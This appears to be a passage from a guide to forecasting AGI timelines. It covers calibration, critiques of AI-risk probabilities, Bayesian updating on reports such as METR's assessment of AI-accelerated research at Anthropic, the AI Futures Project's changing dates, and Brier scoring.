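Correcting for overconfidence can raise the probability of AGI by a given date as well as lower it. A sceptic whose distribution is a bell curve with a median at the end of 2050 and a standard deviation of ten years gives AGI by the end of 2030 a 2% chance. Making the curve 1.6 times as wide raises that to 11%. The same correction makes someone whose median is 2030 less sure that AGI will arrive by 2036.

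Widening every range by the same factor isn't a full solution. Alpert and Raiffa warned against simply telling people to widen their ranges, because the size of the error varied so much between people and between questions. One person's ranges might need doubling, while another's might already be wide enough.

Practice can improve calibration. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that three training sessions produced the same pattern of learning as a longer course. But the improvement carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants had used probabilities quite well on some tasks before training. Weather forecasters, who have years of practice giving probabilities, were well calibrated when they forecast whether something would happen. AI forecasters would probably benefit most from practicing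 with date ranges for AI events due within months, since trivia questions may train a skill that doesn't transfer.

A scenario mixture gives some protection against narrow ranges, because the forecaster has to spell out futures they would otherwise ignore. With the original weights and about 10% of the probability left for "after 2100 or never", the example's 80% interval runs from 2028 to roughly the end of the century.

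### The case against giving numbers at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction have no basis that a government should accept. Their argument covers only the use of these estimates in public policy, but several of its premises also apply to AGI timelines.

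They begin with the principle that a state that limits people's freedom, for example by restricting the release of AI models, owes them reasons they could accept. A probability alone is not such a reason. If somebody announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, a listener would ask for the evidence. The same principle applies when a government uses a predicted AGI date to justify a costly rule.

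Narayanan and Kapoor then consider the three ways a forecaster might justify a probability. One is to count similar events, as insurers do with car accidents. They find nothing similar enough to extinction by AI, and dismiss comparisons with animal extinctions or the industrial revolution. AGI has somewhat better comparisons, such as other technologies that researchers spent decades trying to build. But the choice between them changed the base rate several-fold, so the objection also applies to AGI, though less strongly.

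A forecaster could also deduce a probability from a theory. Nobody has observed a huge asteroid hitting Earth, but scientists can estimate the risk because thousands of smaller impacts show how frequency falls with size. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI. They illustrate this with a timeline argument that assumes AGI would need about as much computation as a human brain. The lack of a theory is their strongest argument against AGI dates. METR's trend is a real measurement, but no theory connects any particular time horizon to AGI, so the chances within the four scenarios rely on judgement to make that connection.

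The remaining option is to rely on the forecaster's judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. These figures differ by a factor of at least 100, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. The wording of a question can matter even more. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes a 2023 survey by the same institute in which the median risk of human extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 750,000 times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

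AGI forecasts vary much less than that. The two sets of weights give probabilities for 2030 that differ by a factor of two, and even LEAP and the AI Futures forecasters differ by less than a factor of ten. That is still too much disagreement to treat 24% as a measurement.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't make up for the lack of other support, partly because skill at predicting elections may not transfer to AI. They also show that ordinary scoring can't detect exaggerated estimates of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which of them was better. The argument about rare events doesn't apply to AGI by 2035, because 46% is not a tiny probability. That forecast is hard to score because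 it yields only one result, after a long wait.

Averaging many guesses doesn't help if the guessers share the same biases, whether because they selected themselves into the group or because they anchored on published medians. This also applies to AGI surveys.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones if the outcome is clear. They cite a Metaculus forecast of a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agree with the 96%, but only because the question defines parity by exams in maths, physics and computer science, a definition they consider too weak to matter for policy. A forecast of AGI as LEAP defines it avoids that weakness, but its outcome is less clear because it depends on a panel's vote about every mainly non-physical occupation.

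### An unstated number is still a number

Some philosophers and economists, including John Maynard Keynes, have doubted that one-off events can have probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor object only that these particular numbers are unreliable. On the subjectivist view, which Lichtenstein and colleagues set out, a probability is a person's degree of belief, and there is no correct value in the outside world for it to match. On this view, 24% is meaningful without a reference class because it is only a measure of how strongly someone expects AGI by 2030. Other people can still ask why they should share that expectation.

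The practical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that decisions depend on such beliefs whether or not anyone writes them down. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) make this point about decisions such as raising the minimum wage or negotiating a trade deal. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion now on a retraining system that would save $5 billion if AGI arrived by the end of 2035, and nothing otherwise. The system is worth buying if the chance of AGI by then is above 20%. A minister who rejects it because nobody can know the probability makes the same choice as someone who thinks the chance is below 20%, but without giving an estimate that others can question.

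A reader makes a similar objection in a comment under the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and that restricting AI development would probably make things worse. The reader asks why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high, and how anyone can be confident about the effect of restrictions when the forecasts are so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in advance by putting the burden of proof on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That is a defensible rule about who has to make the argument, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

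Both sides can agree to look for decisions that stay the same across the credible range. The retraining system passes at both 46% and 29%, so the choice between the two sets of weights doesn't affect it, but it fails at the 14% that LEAP's uncorrected answers imply. A minister who has seen all three figures knows to check, before spending the money, whether LEAP's answers should be corrected.

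## Stating, updating and scoring the forecast

A forecaster who summarizes the mixture's three probabilities as "AGI is likely by 2040" discards most of the information and makes a claim that nobody can check afterwards.

### What to write down

A complete forecast names the event and any conditions, gives probabilities at two or three dates and an 80% interval, and carries the date on which the forecaster made it. For the running example, it could read:

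> This unconditional forecast, made in late November 2026, gives a 24% probability that a system meeting the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI will be on sale by the end of 2030, 46% by the end of 2035, and 71% by the end of 2050. The 80% interval for the arrival date runs from 2028 to roughly 2100.

Readers can use the forecast's date to see which evidence the forecaster had. The forecaster had already accounted for METR's early November assessment of Anthropic when choosing 24%, so a reader who doesn't know the date might adjust for the assessment again.

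In conversation, two probabilities are usually enough, such as "about one chance in four by 2030, and about three in ten that it still isn't here in 2050." This is quick to say and hard to mistake for a prediction of a single year.

### Why "likely" fails

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. After learning that a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds, Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

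Defining words such as "likely" doesn't ensure that readers interpret them as intended. The UN's climate panel gives a probability range for each of its terms, but the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that readers still interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the panel meant, and that readers' opinions about climate change affected their interpretations. Printing the numbers beside the words made interpretations more consistent. Official definitions also conflict. The climate panel uses "likely" for probabilities of at least 66%, while American intelligence agencies use it for 55% to 80%.

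AI forecasters also use vague words for probabilities. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that a superhuman AI researcher "will likely arrive at some point in 2027", which could mean 55% or 85%. For AI that can automate all white-collar work, they gave a range of 35–65%, which is much easier to compare with other forecasts. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing "a reasonable chance" of disaster within six months. Some readers will take that as 10% and others as 50%.

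### How a most likely year became a prediction

A year is more precise than a word, but people misread it too. The scenario *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, one co-author explained that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because he still thought it was the most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. The other authors had later medians, and the co-author suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one.

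Many readers thought the group expected AGI by 2027. A year after publication, Observer was still counting down to "that prophesied AGI moment". When the group published a new model in December 2025, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described the timeline as delayed by about three years. Kokotajlo replied that the group's timelines had already been longer than 2027 when the scenario came out, and were now "a bit longer still", at around 2030. Measured from his actual median, the delay was about two years.

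Detailed scenarios invite this mistake because their authors tend to choose the most likely next event at every step, which leaves out delays. If ten steps each have a 90% chance of happening on schedule, the chance that all ten do is only 35%. Anyone who publishes a scenario should print its probability, or at least the median, next to the year in the title.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord's essay for Forethought argues that most people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His first reason is that well-informed people disagree. Someone who gives a narrow range of years must believe that their equals are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly than they do, although an equal would do so half the time. His second reason is that the experts' own ranges are broad. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of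 fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a lot.

Ord's distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. This is close to the running example, though for a different event. His first reason is weaker for someone who can identify the other side's mistake. But people on both sides think they have identified one, so that belief seldom justifies a narrow range.

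A broad forecast affects planning. Ord wants governments to prepare for early AI more than its probability alone would justify, because they would be least ready for it. He warns officials against choosing whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warns against waiting until the uncertainty clears, since that will probably happen only when AI is already transforming the world.

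If AI arrives late, different preparations will be useful. By 2035 the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections, other companies may lead the field, and China may make far better chips. A plan that depends on today's officials and companies could be useless by then. A new research field or organisation, on the other hand, may need ten years to become valuable. Ord co-founded the charity Giving What We Can in 2009, and it took 17 years to reach 10,000 members.

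He applies this to writing a book, which needs about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book's expected value is 80% of what it would otherwise be. The same calculation can compare two projects. Suppose one produces results after two years and is worth 100 units, another produces results after five years and is worth 150, and neither is worth anything if AGI comes first.

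| | AGI within 2 years | AGI within 5 years | Two-year project | Five-year project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 13% | 29% | 87 | 106 |
| Someone expecting AGI very soon | 60% | 80% | 40 | 30 |

On the running example's numbers, the slower project is still better. It loses only for someone who is fairly sure that AGI is close.

Some people accept Ord's broad range but would still put most effort into preparing for early AI. They argue that fewer people are working on problems that must be solved within three years, and that preparations for early AI often remain useful if it comes late, while the reverse is less often true. This is a good argument about how to divide effort, but it isn't a reason to change the width of the forecast. Zvi, who thinks early superintelligence is a realistic possibility, says that any plan must not assume there is more time than 2027, and must have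 a fallback if the crucial events come later.

### When a finer timeline changes nothing

A campaigner for an international pause on AI development would do much the same work whether AGI was due in 2029 or 2036, so following each forecast revision is a distraction. It can also do harm, because some people drop a good project that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for a faster one that turns out to be worse.

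Before refining a forecast, it helps to know the probability at which the decision would change. The invented retraining system from the previous section was worth buying if AGI had more than a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2035. If the minister starts at 46%, she should cancel only if new evidence is at least about 3.5 times as likely without AGI by that date as with it. A more precise forecast is useful to people whose probability is near such a threshold, like someone choosing between the two projects above, and to officials who haven't decided whether AI deserves their attention.

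### Updating on a new report

To update a scenario mixture, the forecaster estimates how likely the new evidence was under each scenario, multiplies each scenario's weight by that likelihood, and rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

Suppose that in spring 2027 outside evaluators report that AI has doubled the speed of progress at a second company. The forecaster thinks there was a 60% chance of such a report under the acceleration scenario and a 15% chance under each of the others, so the report is four times likelier under acceleration. The weight on acceleration was 30%, and the new one is

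(0.30 × 4) / (0.30 × 4 + 0.70 × 1) = 63%

Now suppose the company has blacked out most of the evidence, so readers can't check whether the evaluators misjudged it. If the possibility of such an error raises the chance of this kind of report under the other scenarios from 15% to 30%, the ratio falls to two.

| | Before | Ratio of four | Ratio of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 30% | 63% | 46% |
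| Lagging work | 35% | 18% | 27% |
| Slowdown | 25% | 13% | 19% |
| Missing piece | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| **AGI by end of 2030** | 24% | 41% | 32% |
| **AGI by end of 2035** | 46% | 65% | 55% |
| **AGI by end of 2050** | 71% | 82% | 77% |

The ratios are assumptions, but the redacted assessment of Anthropic is a real case where such a discount applies. METR was free to publish its top-level conclusions and to disclose whether its findings depended on the missing material. Mother Jones reports that Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate most needs far more and better concrete evidence. One of the assessment's co-authors also received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. None of this reduces the ratio to one, because METR could have reached a less striking conclusion and didn't.

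Evidence against a scenario works the same way. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one. If another company reported a similar result in 2027, and the forecaster thought it half as likely under acceleration as under the other scenarios, both the original 30% for acceleration and the chance of AGI by 2030 would fall to 18%. A forecaster who had seen both hypothetical reports, with ratios of 4 and 0.5, would end at 46% for acceleration regardless of their order.

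It is best to write down the likelihoods before reading the report. Afterwards, almost any finding seems to be what one's favourite scenario predicted.

### Why expected updates cancel out

The forecaster who would move to 63% if the report appears must also move if it doesn't.

| By the end of 2027 | Chance | Weight on acceleration | AGI by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such a report appears | 28.5% | 63% | 41% |
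| No such report appears | 71.5% | 17% | 17% |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 30% | 24% |

The averages equal the starting figures, as they must. If they were higher, the forecaster would already expect to be more confident later and should raise the forecast today. People who react to every alarming report, but never to the absence of one, break this rule, and their forecasts drift upwards whatever happens.

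The rule concerns the average size of updates, so their direction can still be predictable. In the table, the forecaster should be 71.5% sure that the forecast will fall. In a 2023 essay on predictable updating, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. They will almost certainly become slightly more confident, but a 1% chance of dropping to zero balances that small expected rise.

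Because a probability can't fall below zero, there is also a limit on how likely it can be to rise by a large factor. If a forecast of *p* had more than a 1/*x* chance of reaching *x* times *p*, those cases alone would bring its expected future value above *p*. So nobody should give more than a 50% chance that their probability will ever double, or more than a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. Someone at 24% for AGI by 2030 can give at most a 50% chance of ever being at 48%. A sceptic at 1% is inconsistent if they think an impressive new model is quite likely to appear next year and would take them to 10%.

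Carlsmith, who was writing about the risk of an AI catastrophe rather than AI dates, thinks he made this mistake himself. In an earlier report he had put the risk by 2070 at 5% and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. These numbers implied that if he ever saw such AI, he would put the risk at only about 8%. But when he imagined seeing it, he expected to be much more frightened. He thinks this happens because distant events don't feel real, so people accept that AI will improve and are then surprised when it does. The remedy is to imagine next year's expected model as vividly as possible and ask now what one would think on seeing it.

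This assumes that the later reaction will be wiser. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self, who will have more data, but a person with a fear of flying shouldn't raise their estimate of the chance of a crash just because they know they will panic on the plane. A forecaster who has been swept up by product launches before has a similar reason to discount their expected reaction to the next one.

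Some predictable drift in a forecast is legitimate. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a boat has an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and any waterfall has a 10% chance of being deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign saying so a mile downstream. The passengers will probably see no sign, and their estimate of the risk will then rise to 10%.

Forecasts with a deadline drift in the other direction. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028 and nothing else has changed, the running example's figure for 2030 falls from 24% to about 13% because half the time has gone. This fall is the most likely outcome and wouldn't mean the 24% was wrong.

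The cancelling rule also provides a test for overreaction. If updates cancel out, the squares of all the changes in a forecast should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*) by the time the question settles. For a forecast of 24%, that is 0.18. The square of a 17-percentage-point jump, such as from 24% to 41%, is 0.03, so about six such jumps would reach the expected total. If someone's forecast jumped that far every quarter until the end of 2030, the squared changes would add up to two and a half times the expected total, a sign of overreaction.

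### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its timelines more often and more openly than most forecasters. Its headline dates don't form a single series, because the milestone being forecast changed.

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Date | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's most likely year 2027, median 2028 | – |
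| December 2025 | Automated coder | Model's central date May 2031, Kokotajlo's median late 2029 | A better model of how AI automates AI research |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons and a lower requirement |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo 50% before 2029, Lifland's median about 2030 | New methods, with timelines "slightly shorter" |
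| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | "Likely" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows AI down | Mainly METR's assessment of Anthropic |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the median for full coding automation three to five years later than the group's April 2025 model had, mostly because the forecasters had improved their account of how AI speeds up AI research. It would therefore be mostly mistaken to read the later date as a sign that AI had slowed down. In the Japanese press, 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, instead attributed the change to physical limits built into the new model, such as power shortages and delays to data centres.

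By April the dates had moved most of the way back. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several causes. METR had introduced a new version of its test suite, new models had kept to the fast trend, and Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He had also lowered the 80% time horizon that he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That last change, a judgement about what the milestone requires rather than a trend measurement, removes 1.6 doublings. At four months each, it would bring the date forward by about six months, out of a total shift of roughly a year and a half.

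Comparisons with the original scenario also changed over the year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to 75%. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that these averages relied heavily on benchmark scores and data centre construction. The group's own estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, the quantity that matters most to the scenario, was only 17% of what it had predicted. Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's work that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this kind of speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Either the speed-up grew very quickly in 2026 or at least one of the two estimates was badly wrong.

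### Was the November revision proportionate?

The group had good reason to make a large change. In August, its most aggressive model-based distribution, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. When something that unlikely seems to have happened, the forecaster should doubt the model. Suppose he had been 90% confident in it, and the alternative in his mind gave such a speed-up a 40% chance. The observation would cut his confidence in the model to

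(0.90 × 0.04) / (0.90 × 0.04 + 0.10 × 0.40) = 47%

But the speed-up of 1.7 is calculated from METR's rough estimates, not observed directly. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2, which is much less surprising.

The three methods behind the revised dates are also less independent than they seem, because all of them depend largely on information from one company. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation gave late 2027, and extrapolating employees' reported productivity gains gave mid-2028.

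Another method used only the runs of the group's old model that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. Because the old model had given that estimate such a low probability, these runs came from a small and unusually fast part of its range. If the model was wrong in some other way, they could match today's speed-up and still predict later progress poorly. When the group also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May, the dates moved later. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

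Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. An outsider can estimate how strong the evidence for that change needed to be. The figures above don't include his earlier probability for the end of 2027, so the table uses two guesses for it.

| Earlier chance by end of 2027 | After a ratio of two | After a ratio of four | Ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
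| 15% | 26% | 41% | 5.7 |
| 25% | 40% | 57% | 3 |

A ratio between three and six is plausible for someone who trusts METR's reading of the unpublished evidence, but high for someone who sees only the published part. Zvi ended up slightly below 50% for 2027. An outsider who makes a smaller change of the same kind as the group's isn't being stubborn.

Zvi's sharper criticism, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that anyone who made a big revision in November made it too late. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and the companies had been describing rapid internal progress for months. Carlsmith's point applies here. If the report's conclusion was predictable, the group should have changed its forecast before the report came out. The group could fairly answer that a company's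 claims about itself are weaker evidence than an outside assessment, so part of the change had to wait. Carlsmith would also prefer a late correction to none. He advises people whose past numbers now look wrong to say "oops" and change them, rather than defend them for the sake of consistency.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the most common way to grade probabilities. The forecaster records the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then squares the difference between that number and the stated probability. A lower score is better. If AGI arrives by the end of 2030, the running example's 24% will score (0.24 − 1)² = 0.58, and the sceptical weights' 12% will score 0.77. If it doesn't, they will score 0.06 and 0.01. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

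Because the Brier score squares the error, forecasters minimize their expected score by stating the probability they believe. If someone believes an event is 70% likely and says 70%, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 90% to sound decisive or 50% to sound careful would raise it to 0.25.

One confident mistake can undo several good forecasts, as two invented forecasters show on four questions.

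| Question | Bold forecaster | Cautious forecaster | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | Yes |
| B | 70% | 60% | Yes |
| C | 40% | 50% | No |
| D | 20% | 40% | No |
| **Average Brier score** | **0.08** | **0.18** | |

If question A had turned out the other way, the bold forecaster would have scored 0.28 and the cautious one 0.23. Four questions are far too few to tell which forecaster is better.

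Forecasters' scores are comparable only on the same questions, because some sets of questions are easier than others. A simple rule, such as extending the current trend or assuming no change, is a useful baseline, since such rules have outscored many human forecasters. For very rare events, a logarithmic score is more informative than a Brier score. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost identical, but the second person's logarithmic penalty is twice as large.

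### Practising on questions that settle within a year

The 2030 question won't produce a score for four years, so a forecaster has to practise on shorter ones. These would all settle in 2027:

- Will Anthropic publish its own analysis of how fast its AI is progressing by 31 January? Co-founder Sam McCandlish promised one "in the coming weeks" in an early November statement that appears with Chan and Huamani's article.
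- Will METR report a 50% time horizon of at least 160 hours on its TH2 suite by 30 June? A doubling time of 3.6 months gets there in April.
- Will the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index be at least 178 by 30 June? That is about where growth of 15 points a year leads from GPT-6 Astra's 166.
- Will the best score on the Remote Labor Index, last reported at 16.1%, reach 30% by 30 June?

For each question, the forecaster records a probability, one sentence of reasoning and what to do if nobody publishes the figure. Adding one question a week gives about fifty in a year. Some should have nothing to do with AI, because a single surprising model could settle all four questions here in the same direction. When the questions resolve, the forecaster can check calibration by grouping the forecasts by stated probability and, for questions with a numerical answer, counting how many results fell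 inside the 80% intervals.

### What to watch for in 2027

The most useful observations are those that are much more likely in some scenarios than in others. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, asked experts and superforecasters which results would change their minds about a threefold acceleration. If AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, their median probabilities of that acceleration would rise to 20.5% and 18%, respectively. Their forecasts would change little if AI beat people at the day-long tasks in the RE-Bench benchmark, since many already expected that by 2027.

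The thresholds below for time horizons and office tasks come from extending the figures in earlier sections.

| Observation in 2027 | Effect on the forecast | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI has doubled progress at a second company, and publish the evidence | Well up, especially for 2030 | Favours acceleration, with no discount for redactions |
| AI outperforms human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | Up, especially for 2030 | These projects need the judgement that benchmarks mostly leave out |
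| Anthropic's own analysis agrees with METR | Almost no change | McCandlish has already said that many of METR's conclusions match his own |
| Anthropic's own analysis finds a much smaller speed-up | Down | Few people expect it, so it would be more informative |
| METR's best 50% horizon passes 2,000 hours by December | Up | The 3.6-month trend gives about 860 hours |
| METR tests the leading models, and the best horizon is still below 200 hours in December | Down | Growth would be slower than even the 207-day trend |
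| OpenAI's agents succeed on over 75% of four-to-eight-hour tasks by October, on a similar mix of work | Up | Real work would be keeping pace with benchmarks |
| The same figure is below 55% | Down, especially for 2035 | Real work would be improving at about half the pace of benchmarks or less |
| A product learns unfamiliar jobs by doing them, as fast as a new employee | Up, most of all for 2050 | Counts against a missing piece |
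| Leading companies can't raise money and cancel data centres | Down | Favours a slowdown |
| Governments enforce a one-year halt | Down for 2030, little change for 2050 | The delay is short compared with the wait to 2050 |
| The year ends without a superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat down for 2030, further down for anyone who thought it likely | Counts against acceleration |
| LEAP's median date moves a few years earlier | Slightly up | The panellists have seen the same charts |
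| A new model tops the Epoch index by about as much as the trend predicts | No change | The forecast already assumes it |
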